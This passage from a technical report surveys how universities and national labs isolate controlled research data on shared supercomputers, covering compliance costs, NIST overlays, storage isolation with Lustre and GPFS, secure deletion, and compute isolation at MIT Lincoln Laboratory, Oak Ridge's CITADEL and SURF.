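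SDSC's *TSCC COMPLIANCE Acceptable Use Policy for CUI/CAD / NIST 800-171–Compliant Operations* draws the boundary around the compliant login and compute nodes, the designated storage, and the authentication, scheduling and management systems that support them. A scheduler shared by compliant and non-compliant nodes would therefore be in scope. In *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research* (Bruch, 2026), SDSC's security chief said that the review covered the entire TSCC environment.

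Researchers' own computers are outside the boundary, so the assessment does not cover them, but users still view the data on them. SDSC forbids users to download controlled data or take screenshots of it, but does not monitor their computers, so it relies on users to comply.

TSCC restricts software less than REED does. Users can install programs in their own directories, and the login nodes can reach sites such as GitHub. But TSCC has no backups, and SDSC bans ITAR, EAR and HIPAA data. Of the three datasets in the earlier example, only the genomes could go there.

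TSCC's compliance also rests on the university's own judgement, whereas outside assessors certified Purdue and NC State. For defence work under CMMC, SDSC's *Regulatory Compliance* directs researchers to a separate enclave in Microsoft's government cloud.

SDSC publishes prices for both compliant and ordinary nodes, which gives an unusually direct measure of what compliance costs a researcher. The rates below are for University of California users. The compliant rates come from SDSC's *TSCC NIST 800-171 Compliant Environment*, and the ordinary rates come from its *TSCC Condo* and *TSCC Hotel*.

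| Charge | Ordinary | Compliant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, once per node | $2,519 | $5,039 | 2.0 |
| Operation of a purchased CPU node, per year | $1,417 | $2,382 | 1.7 |
| Operation of a purchased GPU node, per year | $4,668 | $7,889 | 1.7 |
| Pay-as-you-go, per core-hour | $0.0352 | $0.1402 | 4.0 |

A lab that buys its own hardware pays a smaller premium for compliance than the ratios suggest. SDSC estimates that a server with eight NVIDIA L40S GPUs costs $74,000. Assuming the hardware price and the rates stay the same, buying, setting up and running it for the usual five years costs about $99,900 on the ordinary cluster and $118,500 on the compliant one, or about 19 per cent more. A project that buys 100,000 core-hours as it goes pays $3,520 on the ordinary cluster and $14,020 on the compliant one, so the premium is proportionally largest for small or occasional users.

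### What SP 800-234 changes

NIST SP 800-171 derives from SP 800-53, a much larger catalogue of federal security controls. NIST sorts that catalogue into low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a breach would do. SP 800-234, the security overlay for supercomputers, adjusts the moderate baseline. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) tailored 60 controls in the final version, published in May. The 2025 draft contained 288 controls, so most apply to a supercomputer without special guidance.

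Some open clusters are below the moderate baseline. The *Data Security Policy* of NLR, a US national energy laboratory, places the laboratory's clusters at the low baseline. These clusters rely on passwords and file permissions, provide no explicit encryption and may not hold export-controlled data.

Universities may use the overlay voluntarily, but it doesn't replace contract terms. NC State's IT systems cannot meet SP 800-53, so the university asks sponsors to remove the standard from contracts or accept a less demanding one. The overlay can still help a university explain to an assessor why a rule written for office computers doesn't fit a cluster. In the draft, Guo and colleagues give their reasons control by control, and several involve a direct conflict between security and speed.

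**Encryption between nodes.** The moderate baseline requires operators to protect data in transit, normally by encrypting it. The draft keeps this requirement for connections from outside but accepts that encrypting traffic inside the cluster may be impractical for now. Operators can instead use a private network that outside machines cannot reach, but this does not stop an intruder who controls a node from reading the traffic that reaches it.

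An office computer can scan its whole disk for malicious software overnight, but a parallel file system is often too large for that. If every node ran its own scan, they would all read the same files. The draft favors scanning programs as they run. To find vulnerabilities, staff can check one copy of the system image that many identical nodes use. The draft also relies on users' own computers to scan files before upload. On TSCC those computers are outside the boundary, so SDSC would rely on scans it doesn't monitor.

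**Ending idle sessions.** A terminal left open gives the next person in the room access to the data. But a researcher who appears idle may be waiting hours for other nodes to finish, and disconnecting her could end an interactive job and lose her place in the queue. The draft allows longer limits than an office would use, and says that operators often set no limit on how long users can go before logging in again. It suggests screen locks on users' computers and tools that keep a program running after its owner disconnects. TSCC ends sessions after 90 minutes of inactivity, which is still fairly strict for a cluster.

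**Logging.** When one job runs on hundreds of nodes, each may record the same event, and the volume can slow the machine. Under the draft, operators should remove duplicates and log the management zone in most detail, then the access zone, then storage and compute nodes. That order makes sense for catching an intruder who is trying to take over the cluster, but it is less helpful if an authorised user has copied a dataset. The best evidence then may be the record of which files the user opened, which Weber's operators do track.

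The draft also says a cluster with several tenants may need its own additional overlay. A shared cluster with a compliant section, such as TSCC, would be an obvious candidate.

### From contract clause to first login

If a defence company wants to subcontract part of a project to an engineering professor, the first sign that she needs an enclave is usually a clause number in the draft contract. Purdue lists five defence clauses to look for, including DFARS 252.204-7012, which imposes NIST SP 800-171. Utah State University's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* gives its researchers guidelines for spotting such terms themselves and then bringing in the IT and research offices.

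What happens next varies by university. UCR Research Computing's *Secure Enclave Project Onboarding Checklist (NIST 800-171)* is unusually detailed. At Riverside, the professor would go through roughly these steps:

1. She meets the research computing team, which confirms that she needs the enclave and explains the shared costs. She and her department head sign a memorandum that sets out the charges.
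2. Staff use an AI tool to draft a data security plan. Her team adds the name of everyone who needs access, a security specialist reviews the plan against NIST SP 800-171, and all parties sign it.
3. An engineer creates a separate Google Cloud project for her lab, with its own firewall rules and virtual machines. Users can connect only through a gateway machine. This work can go on while the plan is waiting for signatures.
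4. Staff install the lab's software and create an account for each person in the plan, with multi-factor authentication.
5. The whole team attends a compulsory Zoom session on their responsibilities and the rules for moving data in and out.
6. Staff help transfer the data, check that the logs reach a central store, install security software on the virtual machines and email the login details.

The last step has a weakness because the checklist puts the data transfer before the checks on logging and the security software. If staff follow it in order, controlled data will already be in the enclave when they find out whether the logs work. Doing the checks before the transfer would take no extra work.

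A project on TSCC has less to wait for because the cluster already exists. The campus compliance office verifies who may use the data, the users sign the acceptable use policy, the lead researcher signs a memorandum about costs, and staff create the accounts. A lab that buys its own nodes also has to wait for the hardware.

### One enclave or many

The cost of assessment is a reason for departments to share one enclave rather than give each lab its own. CASC quotes federal estimates of $104,670 for an outside assessment at a smaller institution and $117,768 at a larger one. If those figures are about right, five labs with separate enclaves would pay more than $500,000 in total, while one large enclave would cost little more to assess than a small one. Self-assessment is cheaper, at $37,196 and $48,827 respectively, but sharing would still save money. The estimates exclude the machines themselves.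 Hardware, storage and staff for a fully isolated system could cost millions of dollars a year.

Skilled staff are scarce too. CU Boulder had only a few security analysts for the whole campus, yet it wrote a security plan for each project that needed one until it built a central enclave. The University of Iowa (2026) planned to open a central enclave in November 2026 so that research teams would not have to design and certify their own.

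One reason to run several enclaves is that, in a shared one, a rule limiting who may administer one dataset applies to all of them unless the university can divide the administrators' access. CHPC's *Citadel environment*, at the University of Utah, takes controlled-access genomes and other data under NIST SP 800-171, while projects that involve only health records go to a different environment. The law does not require this separation, and the University of Nebraska accepts CUI, patient records and ITAR data in the same enclave.

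Security is the other reason. An intruder who gains root on a single campus enclave may reach every controlled dataset the university holds. Several small enclaves would limit the damage, but only if they don't share administrator accounts and each has enough staff to keep it patched. A neglected department enclave could easily be less safe than a well-run central one.

Riverside's arrangement looks like the best compromise for most universities. One team maintains the templates, training and monitoring, but each lab has its own cloud project and firewall rules, so a mistake in one project doesn't necessarily expose the others. This separation is harder to achieve on a physical cluster, where projects inside the boundary normally share a scheduler and a file system. Even if assessors approve the whole cluster, one project's members may still be able to read another's files unless the storage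 isolates each project.

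## Project-isolated storage

Storage is project-isolated if only a project's members can read its files or see that they exist, and only while working within that project. The second condition matters for people who belong to more than one project. The doctoral student in the earlier example may use both the genomes and the Medicare extract, but she may not copy either dataset into the other project's folder, because people whom that dataset's agreement doesn't cover could then read it.

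Operators have four main ways to isolate projects. They can set permissions that users cannot loosen, limit what each node can mount, encrypt each project's files with a separate key, or give each project its own file system. The methods later in this list generally take more work, but no single method is the best defence against every kind of intruder.

### Permissions that users cannot loosen

Lincoln Laboratory limits users' freedom to decide who may read their files. Prout and colleagues explain that each user's default group contains only that user, and that root owns the home directories. A user can work inside her home directory but cannot change the permissions on its top-level folder. Other users cannot get through that folder, so they cannot read the files below it even if she sets loose permissions on them.

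Elsewhere on the system, the laboratory relies on a change to the Linux kernel called smask, short for security mask. Linux already has a umask, a setting that removes chosen permissions from every new file, but users can change it or add the permissions back later. The smask removes all permissions for anyone other than the file's owner and group, and users cannot override it. If someone runs `chmod 777`, which normally gives the whole cluster full access to a file, only the owner and group get access. Users also cannot share a file with a group they don't belong to. The Lustre file system originally read the umask directly, so it ignored the smask until the laboratory contributed a fix.

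This approach needs no extra hardware and works with thousands of users and groups. Prout and colleagues contrast it with stricter access-control systems that divide a machine into a few coarse zones. Those systems have found few customers, and Seagate has stopped selling a storage appliance of this kind.

Enforced permissions have two important weaknesses. A Linux program normally runs with all of its user's group memberships, so a member of two projects can copy a file from one to the other with a single command. The node's kernel applies the mask, so an intruder with root on that node can bypass it.

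### What a node cannot mount

A node cannot read a folder that it cannot mount. Lustre lets a node mount one subdirectory, called a fileset, instead of the whole file system. This is a convenience and does not isolate projects on its own. AWS, which offers Lustre as a cloud service, warns that a client can remount the file system with a different fileset or with none.

The servers therefore have to impose the limit, and in Lustre they do this with nodemaps. A nodemap is a set of rules for a group of client machines. Vef and Buisson (2025), in *Lustre Nodemap Update*, describe how it works:

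1. When a node connects, the server looks up its network identifier, such as 192.168.1.101@tcp, and finds the nodemap whose address range includes it. A default nodemap covers all other machines, and the operator can set it to refuse them.
2. The server lets the node mount only the filesets in its nodemap. The project's folder appears to be the top of the file system, so users don't even see the names of neighbouring projects.
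3. Each time a user opens a file, the server translates the user and group IDs from the node into the IDs on the file system. With an offset of 100,000, for example, user 530 becomes user 100,530. The server can refuse an ID that has no translation or treat it as an unprivileged user.

By default, the server also treats root on the node as an unprivileged user (root squash). This slows down an intruder with root, who can still switch to a project member's account and open that person's files. The amount of data the intruder can steal depends on what the fileset contains.

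All of this depends on the server identifying each node correctly. Buisson (2024), in *Lustre Nodemap Update*, writes that filesets guarantee isolation as long as the operator can trust the clients' network identifiers. An intruder with root access to a node might give it another project's address. To guard against this, the operator can issue a secret key for each nodemap. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, explains that the server finds the nodemap from the address and then checks that the client holds the matching key, so a node using another project's address fails the check.

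*Simplified Multi-Tenancy for Data Driven Personalized Health Research* (Moreno, 2018) describes a medical cluster at ETH Zurich on which each group of nodes with the same access rights has its own virtual network. The network switches enforce the separation, so an intruder who takes over one node cannot use it to reach another group.

Nodemaps are harder to use on an open cluster, where a node may process genomes and then run a climate model an hour later. A change to an ordinary nodemap takes tens of seconds to reach all the servers. Lustre 2.17 introduced dynamic nodemaps, which exist only in the servers' memory and suit a single job. A dynamic nodemap inherits the rules of a permanent one and can only tighten them, unless the operator allows otherwise. The same release lets an operator ban a suspicious node immediately, even if it has already mounted the file system.

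A node can still belong to only one tenant at a time (The Lustre Collective, *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026*, 2026). Lustre's developers plan to identify tenants by their keys instead of their addresses, so that one node can serve several. The servers would then accept any machine with the right key, unless the operator had banned its address. An intruder who copied a key from one node could use it on another, so operators who adopt this method would be wise to keep their networks separate too.

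GPFS offers a weaker version of the same idea. In IBM's reference design for sharing GPFS storage, each tenant runs its own small cluster and mounts the file system from a central storage cluster. The storage administrator lists the filesets that each tenant may see. But IBM's *Fileset access control for remote clusters* warns that this is not "a hard security boundary" and that the storage administrator must fully trust root on the tenant's cluster. *GPFS encryption with multiple remote tenants*, a practitioner's worked example, explains that the client enforces the restriction, so a rogue client could override it.

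IBM recommends filesets for sites with hundreds or thousands of tenants, but in version 6.0 this access control supports only 31 tenant clusters per file system. IBM plans to raise the limit.

### A key for each project

Lustre and GPFS can both encrypt files on the node that uses them. As IBM (2020) explains for GPFS, the data then stay encrypted on the network as well as on disk.

Lustre uses fscrypt, a Linux library for encrypting folders. Ceph, another storage system, describes the same method in the documentation for its development version. Buisson (2020), in *documentation for client-side encryption*, explains how Lustre derives the keys. Each encrypted folder, with everything below it, has a master key. When a user creates a file, the node generates a random 16-byte number called a nonce, stores it with the file, and calculates:

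file key = HKDF-SHA512(master key, nonce)

HKDF-SHA512 is a one-way function, so someone who learns the key to one file cannot derive the master key from it. GPFS also gives each file its own key, but stores that key encrypted ("wrapped") with a master key kept on a separate server.

The two systems differ in what they hide from storage administrators. In Lustre, only the clients need the keys. A file's size, permissions and timestamps are visible on the servers, but its name has been hidden since version 2.15. In IBM's design, each tenant has only its own key, but the storage cluster has access to all of them. IBM acknowledges that encryption therefore cannot stop a malicious storage administrator who has access to the keys.

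GPFS also leaves all metadata unencrypted. In the practitioner's example, which deliberately gave one tenant access to another's fileset, the tenant could see a file's name and its size of 10 bytes, but the system refused to open it. The size of a model file can hint at which model it contains. For instance, a 140-gigabyte file would fit the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier.

Encryption does not replace permissions. Buisson (2022) writes in *Lustre Client Encryption* that it "is not an ACL mechanism", meaning it doesn't control which users may open a file. Once a project member unlocks an encrypted folder on a node, other users of that node can read it if the permissions allow. An intruder who can read the node's kernel memory can also take every key in use there.

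Lustre's encryption can in principle keep storage administrators out of a project folder, and the University of Tübingen gives its users instructions for encrypting their own. A project administrator creates a lock for the folder and adds a password-protected key for each member. An unattended batch job has no one to type the password, so the university suggests keeping it in a file that only the user can read. That file cannot be inside the encrypted folder, and if the user leaves it elsewhere on the cluster's storage, a storage administrator can still read it and unlock the project.

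The University of Münster's *Data Encryption* describes a method that avoids the password file. Users encrypt the password with the service that Slurm uses to authenticate nodes, and Slurm keeps the encrypted password in its database until the job starts. System administrators can still decrypt it, and Münster warns that the method works only if users can trust the compute node and the management servers. Göttingen's encrypted containers are a more ambitious attempt to protect data from a cluster's own administrators.

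Encryption also slows file access. In Buisson's first benchmarks, it slowed sequential writing by 30 to 35 per cent and reading by 20 to 25 per cent. A year later, *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2023) reported smaller losses: 5 to 10 per cent for large writes, 15 per cent for small writes, and less than 10 per cent for reading. Tübingen still tells users to expect a performance loss of up to 30 per cent, depending on what they run.

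### A separate file system

The operator can also give a project its own file system, on its own disks, and let only that project's nodes mount it. IBM recommends this for sites that need to strictly isolate dozens of tenants. One GPFS cluster can hold up to 256 file systems.

The main drawback of isolating each project's storage is inflexibility. Staff must add disks when a project needs more room, and they cannot easily lend it another project's unused space. The Lustre Collective adds that a tenant's storage speed depends on its capacity, so a small project may get slow storage. Sites can compromise by putting all their protected projects on one file system, separate from the open storage, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory does with Arx. The operator must still separate the protected projects from one another.

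A separate file system provides little isolation if every node on the cluster mounts it, because an intruder with root on any of those nodes could reach the data. It may also share administrators with other file systems. In IBM's design, one storage cluster owns all the tenants' file systems, and its administrators manage them all.

### How the four methods compare

The table shows what each method achieves without help from the others, apart from ordinary file permissions.

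| Who is trying to read the files | Enforced permissions | Restricted mounts | Key per project | Separate file system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another user | Cannot read them, but may see some file names | Cannot see them from a node that may not mount the folder | Cannot read them while the folder is locked; after that, only permissions keep her out | Cannot see them from a node that may not mount the file system |
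| A member of two projects | Can copy files between projects | Cannot copy directly if each node mounts only one project | Can unlock both folders and copy | Cannot copy directly if each node mounts only one project |
| An intruder with root on an ordinary node | Can read every project | Lustre: can read only what the node may mount, if the servers verify its identity. GPFS: may be able to read other filesets | Can take the data and keys of any project unlocked on that node | Can read nothing if the node may not mount the file system |
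| A storage administrator | Can read everything | Can read everything | Lustre: can see sizes and dates, but needs a key or password to read contents. IBM's GPFS design: can read everything | Can read everything, unless the project has its own administrators |
| A thief with a disk | Can read what is on it | Can read what is on it | Cannot read file contents | Can read what is on it, but it holds only one project's data |

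Encryption is the only one of the four methods that protects the contents of a stolen disk. IBM's *Encryption* describes it as making data unreadable to anyone without the keys. But it does little against an intruder on a node where a project is running, and a restricted mount or a separate file system gives better protection there. The Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security* recommends combining methods. A typical site with several tenants isolates them with nodemaps and filesets, verifies nodes with keys, and encrypts files that must stay secret even from storage administrators.

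ETH Zurich's experience suggests that people sometimes ask for encryption when they need isolation. The university first chose GPFS because its customers asked for encryption, though according to Moreno they "did not mean encryption but isolation". At the time, GPFS allowed only eight encryption keys per file system and made it hard to give each tenant a separate network, so ETH moved to Lustre.

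Project isolation is hardest to enforce for a user who belongs to two projects, because she has permission to read both sets of files. ETH let some groups of nodes mount two datasets, which Moreno called "dangerous but possible", and relied on users not to move data between them. A stricter cluster could make the user choose a project for each job and mount only that project's folder on the job's nodes. She would also need a separate home directory for each project, because she could use a shared one to carry files between them.

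### Shared reference data

Ten projects may need the same collection of genomes. If each keeps its own copy, they waste space, and someone must later destroy all ten copies. Before version 2.17, a Lustre nodemap could have only one fileset, which made sharing awkward. It can now have up to 255 additional filesets, and the operator can make any of them read-only. A project's nodes can therefore mount a private folder for their own work and a read-only folder of reference data.

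Lincoln Laboratory gives selected support staff a tool called `smask_relax` for sharing material that everyone may use. It opens a session in which they can make datasets, AI models and software readable by the whole cluster. Other users cannot do this, which prevents them from exposing a model file to the whole cluster by mistyping a permission.

A read-only mount stops users from changing the data, but they can still copy them into their own folders. The mount also applies to a whole node, so if a data-use agreement covers only three of a project's ten members, the other seven can see the dataset there unless permissions keep them out.

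An encrypted reference dataset needs its own key, which several projects must share. When a project leaves, the key's administrator can remove its members' passwords, but fscrypt cannot replace the master key. A former member who had kept that key could decrypt the files if she could still reach them, so the operator should remove the project's mount at the same time as the passwords.

### Snapshots and backups

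A snapshot preserves a file system as it was at a particular moment, so that users can recover files they have deleted or damaged. Old snapshots may therefore still contain a file that the university has promised to destroy.

The Minnesota Supercomputing Institute tried to keep dbGaP genomes on its general storage, a 4-petabyte system attached to all of its computing services. As many as 40 groups at the University of Minnesota used dbGaP. The controls on the data included disabling backups, so staff created a volume called "single_copy" and turned off its snapshots (Bollig and Wilgenbusch, 2018, *From Bare Metal to Virtual*).

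The volume was still in the same global namespace as everybody else's files, so users could reach all of them from the same machines. Someone could accidentally copy a genome file to another volume, where an automatic snapshot would preserve it. To comply with the rules, staff would then have to purge the snapshots on the general storage, including those that unrelated researchers depended on. A user could also open the file permissions by mistake and expose the genomes to people with no right to see them.

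Bollig and Wilgenbusch present these as risks and report no such leak. Even so, staff put a lot of effort into training users to avoid these risks, and the institute decided the arrangement was only a stopgap. It built a separate cloud called Stratus, with its own Ceph storage and two-factor login, and had it in production in less than 18 months.

The special volume was a weak safeguard because the ban on snapshots did not cover data copied to other volumes. Lincoln's smask would have prevented the careless permissions but not the copying. Restricted mounts could have prevented both if the nodes that handled genomes had been unable to write to any other volume. Stratus comes closer to this, but its users can still send open-access data, including genome-derived results that qualify as open, to the institute's general storage.

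Where the rules allow backups, encrypting them makes them safer to keep. ETH encrypts its backup tapes, so data leave the medical cluster only in encrypted form. GPFS keeps encrypted files encrypted in its snapshots.

Lustre's encryption makes backups harder because a backup program cannot open an encrypted file without the key. Administrators would have to collect their users' keys or make unencrypted copies, which would defeat the purpose of the encryption. Copying the encrypted contents would not be enough, because restoring a file also requires its nonce, its encrypted name and its true size. Buisson showed a prototype in 2023 that saved all of these without the key. A university that plans to rely on something similar should first check that it can restore a project.

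### Scratch and temporary files

Programs often write intermediate results outside the project folder, in a shared temporary directory, on a node's local disk or in scratch space (fast storage for short-term use). A program that trains an AI model also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at intermediate stages, and a late checkpoint may be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. If the project folder is encrypted but the scratch space isn't, only file permissions protect the data there.

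Münster avoids part of this problem by telling users to open the decrypted view of their data in the job's temporary directory, which the system erases when the job ends. The data on permanent storage stay encrypted throughout.

GPFS can use a disk in the compute node as a read-only cache, and the operator can choose to let it hold decrypted data. IBM's *Encryption and a local read-only cache (LROC) device* warns that the operator must then protect the disk in some other way. A self-encrypting disk would do this, but IBM's guarantee of secure deletion would no longer apply, because GPFS does not manage that disk's key. Decrypted data left in memory is a smaller concern. When a user relocks a Lustre folder, the node frees the memory that held the decrypted data without wiping it, so fragments may survive for a while.

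Stratus has a cache for active parts of dbGaP that automatically deletes each file after at most 60 days. This works well for data that researchers can download again, but the cache would be a poor place to store their results.

### Proving that the data are gone

When a data-use agreement ends, the university may have to certify that it has destroyed every copy of the data. Deleting the files isn't enough, because an ordinary deletion removes a file's directory entry but can leave its contents on the disk until something overwrites them. Snapshots and backups may also hold copies. If the university has encrypted every copy with the same key, it can make them all unreadable at once by destroying that key.

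IBM's *Secure deletion* gives a procedure for a GPFS fileset in which some files must go and others must stay. After deleting the unwanted files in the usual way, the administrator:

1. creates a new master key and sets the system to use it for new files;
2. rewraps the keys of all the surviving files with the new master key;
3. deletes the old master key, so that nobody can decrypt the deleted files;
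4. clears the old key from the memory of every node that has ever read or written a file with it.

The last step may have to cover most of the nodes in an open cluster, since a project's jobs could have run on almost any of them. Restricted mounts reduce that number. If each project has its own key, the first two steps are unnecessary when the whole project ends, because no files have to survive. The administrator must still check that the key hasn't been used for another file system, or those data will be lost too.

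IBM's *Encryption and snapshots* tells administrators to delete encrypted snapshots before destroying their keys, because otherwise they can no longer remove the snapshots. IBM's newer checklist for removing a tenant lists deleting the key before deleting the filesets and does not mention snapshots. An administrator would be safer deleting the snapshots and files first and the key last.

Deleting a lock from the cluster doesn't destroy the key if a backup exists. Tübingen regularly backs up its users' locks and password-protected keys, and advises them to keep their own copies. This sensibly protects against accidental loss, but anyone with a backup and an old password could still decrypt a surviving copy of the data. The university would have to destroy those backups before it could truthfully certify that the data were gone.

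Destroying a key also does not affect copies that users made before they turned on encryption. Tübingen warns that such files may be recoverable even after a user has overwritten and deleted them, especially from solid-state drives, so it is better to encrypt the data from the start.

If a project has had its own disks, the operator can erase them entirely. According to IBM's *Secure data deletion*, some drives can do this instantly by changing their internal encryption key. Erasing shared disks this way would destroy every user's files.

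An operator can document that staff destroyed a key, removed the snapshots and cleared the nodes. It is harder to show that no project member saved an unencrypted copy elsewhere. Lustre's audit records can narrow the search by showing who opened the files, but the university still has to ask those people what they did with the data.

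## Isolating the computation: users, nodes and borrowed parts of a supercomputer

A program has to load data into memory to compute on them, and the mounts and keys that protect the stored files do not protect that copy. When the doctoral student runs a job on genomes from a well-isolated project folder, the genomes sit unencrypted in the node's memory, and some may be in a GPU. Her program sends intermediate results to other nodes over the interconnect. Its command line, which other users can often read, may name the dataset. When the job ends, the scheduler gives the same node to an unrelated user.

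SATRE, the British specification for TREs, states in *Computing technology and Information Security* that a TRE using shared high-performance machines must keep users and data from different projects apart at all times. The operator could, for example, wipe all sensitive data from a node before anyone else uses it.

An operator can separate the users of an open cluster from one another, prepare nodes specially for each protected job, or lend part of the machine to an organisation that runs it as its own enclave. These arrangements differ mainly in whom the data owner must still trust.

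### Separating users on an open cluster

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tries to give each user the impression of being the only one on the machine. It does this partly by enforcing file permissions, and Prout and colleagues apply the same idea to running programs, the job queue, GPUs and the network. They focused on the system because they could not secure the code that users run. Researchers had already tried adding encryption to the libraries that pass messages between nodes, but few people adopted the results.

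Linux publishes details of every running program in a folder called `/proc`, and by default any user can read most of them. These details include the program's command line, which may contain a file path, a patient number or a password. The laboratory mounts the folder with the option `hidepid=2`, which hides programs that belong to other users. This setting had already protected the laboratory's systems from a Slurm security flaw when the flaw became public in 2020. Support staff sometimes need to find out whose job is overloading a node, so selected staff have a tool called `seepid` that lifts the restriction for one session.

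Slurm can reveal much the same information through its queue. Its `PrivateData` setting hides other people's jobs, including their names, commands and working directories.

On many clusters, the scheduler packs several users' jobs onto one node to keep it busy. Those users then share a kernel, and if one job uses up the node's memory, everybody's jobs there fail. A user can request a node exclusively for one job, but someone who did this for thousands of small jobs would waste most of each node. Lincoln instead gives whole nodes to users, so once the student has a job on a node, only her own jobs can fill the remaining space. Other people cannot log in to that node either, because the laboratory lets users connect only to nodes where they have a job running. Many people still share the login, data-transfer and interactive debugging nodes, so hiding users' programs from one another still matters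 there.

GPUs need separate treatment because they have no equivalent of file ownership for the data in their memory. The laboratory sets the permissions on each GPU's device file so that only the user assigned that GPU by the scheduler can open the file. When the job ends, the scheduler runs a script that clears the GPU using the manufacturer's procedure, because data left behind by an AI job could include model weights.

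These restrictions also apply inside containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. Users must build containers on their own computers because building one requires administrator rights that the laboratory does not give them.

### A firewall that checks users

An ordinary firewall filters traffic by address and port number (the number that identifies a service on a machine). This works poorly inside a cluster, where any user's job may run on any node and use almost any port. If a user starts a notebook server on a compute node and forgets to set a password, everyone on the internal network may be able to open it.

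Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall*, describe a firewall that decides by user. When one program tries to connect to another:

1. The kernel on the receiving node holds the first packet and hands it to a background program called netid.
2. Netid queries a second program, ident2, for the owners of both ends. Ident2 looks up the local owner itself and gets the remote owner from the copy of ident2 on the other node.
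3. Netid allows the connection if the same user owns both programs, or if the connecting user belongs to the listening program's primary group. It also allows connections to system services.
4. The kernel records the connection and lets later packets through without another check.

A user's primary group normally contains only herself, so by default nobody else can connect to her programs. To share a service with her project, she switches her session to the project's group before starting the service. The same rules apply when she opens a notebook through the laboratory's web portal.

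The firewall checks only the start of each connection, so it did not noticeably slow large transfers. It slowed programs that open many short connections much more. When each thread in a test opened 1,000 connections, the firewall added about 90 per cent to the total time with one to seven threads, and more with additional threads. A library that registers a program's connections in advance reduced the added time to about 35 per cent for up to five threads. A job that trains an AI model usually keeps its connections open for hours, so it should lose very little time.

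### The leaks and the people that remain

Prout and colleagues concede three leaks. Users can see the names, but not the contents, of one another's files in shared temporary folders. Programs on the same node can communicate through abstract sockets, which are local connections that have no file and therefore no file permissions. Programs can also exchange data directly over InfiniBand. Most set up the exchange over an ordinary network connection, which the firewall checks, but programs that use InfiniBand's own connection manager avoid the check.

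The file names and sockets are mainly a problem on login nodes, since a compute node has only one user at a time. Direct InfiniBand traffic is more serious because it runs between compute nodes. An insider could use it to pass controlled data to an accomplice outside the project, and a program that accepts such connections without checking who made them could accidentally expose its data.

Administrator access is a larger gap than any of these leaks. Anyone with root on a node can read the memory of every program there and turn off the protections. Ident2 accepts responses only from a port that root can open and ordinary users cannot, so an intruder with root on one node could also pose as any user on the cluster to the firewalls on other nodes.

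Prout and colleagues present the design as a way to keep damage from faulty code within one user's account, and it seems well suited to that. A data owner who relies on it must still trust every administrator, the kernel on every node, and anything an earlier user may have left on a node.

### One protected job on Frontier

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), part of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, runs Frontier, a supercomputer for open science. It uses a framework called CITADEL to run protected jobs on the same compute nodes and to deal with what earlier users leave behind on them.

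OLCF introduced CITADEL in 2021, when its main machine was Summit. Staff had built a prototype to analyse health data from the Million Veteran Program, a research programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors' notes were one difficulty, because software can remove names from the structured fields of a medical record but not reliably from free text. The notes therefore had to stay in a protected environment and could not go to Summit.

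A red team of security professionals tested CITADEL before the laboratory approved it, and an outside body accredited it. The announcement doesn't describe what the testers tried or found, so the announcement is only modest evidence of how hard the system is to break. CITADEL accepts patient records and ITAR data, both of which San Diego bans from its compliant cluster.

Suppose the doctoral student joins a CITADEL project on patient records. OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)* describes the path her job would take:

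1. OLCF approves the project after a peer review, an export-control review and the necessary agreements.
2. The student receives a user ID for that project alone, in the form `userid_project_mde`. If she belonged to three protected projects, she would have three IDs and three home directories.
3. OLCF adds her network address to an approved list. She cannot connect directly from any other address.
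4. She logs in with two-factor authentication to a separate login node. It has the same hardware and software as Frontier's ordinary login nodes but cannot reach the internet.
5. She submits the job to a special queue called `batch-spi`, which users cannot reach from the ordinary login nodes.
6. The compute nodes reboot into a system image that restricts their connections and mounts only Arx, a GPFS file system that the open side of Frontier cannot see.
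7. When the job ends, the nodes reboot again before they return to general use.

Separate user IDs stop a student who belongs to two projects from simply copying files between them, which ordinary group permissions allow. Each ID belongs only to its own project's groups, so a program running under one ID cannot open the other project's files. The student could still log in under both IDs and retype what she saw, or try to move files out of one project and into the other, but she could hardly do either by accident.

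OLCF separates sponsors in the same way. It keeps patient data from the Department of Veterans Affairs apart from patient data from CMS, although HIPAA covers both.

The reboots clear what earlier jobs left in memory, so the node starts with a known copy of the operating system and none of the previous user's programs. An intruder who gained root during an ordinary job would normally lose it in the reboot, unless they had altered the node's firmware. The second reboot protects the patients' data in the same way from whoever uses the node next. Arx also holds the home directories and scratch space, so a program's intermediate files can stay on protected storage.

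OLCF warns that rebooting may slightly delay the start of a job. The delay hardly matters for a twelve-hour simulation, but it would be irritating for someone debugging a script with a series of two-minute jobs.

### Getting software in

The lack of internet access causes more trouble than the reboots. Researchers often install software with scripts that download dozens of packages from public sites, and those scripts fail on a CITADEL login node. But programs built for the open side of Frontier run unchanged inside CITADEL, which has the same compilers and libraries. Users can bring in their own code and packages through dedicated data-transfer nodes, using the Globus file-transfer service.

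If a build still needs the internet, OLCF may create a partner project on open Frontier. The student would build the software there, in a folder that she can write to from the open side but only read from inside CITADEL. The read-only rule prevents a protected job from writing patient records into a folder on the open side.

This arrangement controls which way files move, and OLCF does not have to inspect every package. A malicious package could therefore still get in. It could then read whatever the student can read and corrupt her results, but it could not easily send the data anywhere.

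With CITADEL, a data owner needs to trust Frontier's other users much less, but must still trust OLCF's administrators, who control the boot image, the queue and Arx. Protected and open jobs also run on the same machine, so an intruder who took over its management systems might be able to change the image that every protected node boots from.

### Virtual clusters in the Netherlands

SURF, which runs the Dutch national research supercomputers, isolated its protected jobs without altering the underlying cluster. *Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (Scheerman, Zarrabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which SURF built on a 2,000-node machine called Cartesius. The system was designed for records that Statistics Netherlands holds on the whole Dutch population. By law, the agency may not release data that could identify a person or a company.

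The design uses virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers but run on a physical one, called the host. SURF launches clusters of them as ordinary Slurm jobs. Each project has one small virtual machine for preparing data and code, which runs until the project ends. When researchers need more power, SURF adds larger virtual machines, each occupying a full node, and destroys them afterwards. Researchers submit their work to a second copy of Slurm inside the virtual cluster.

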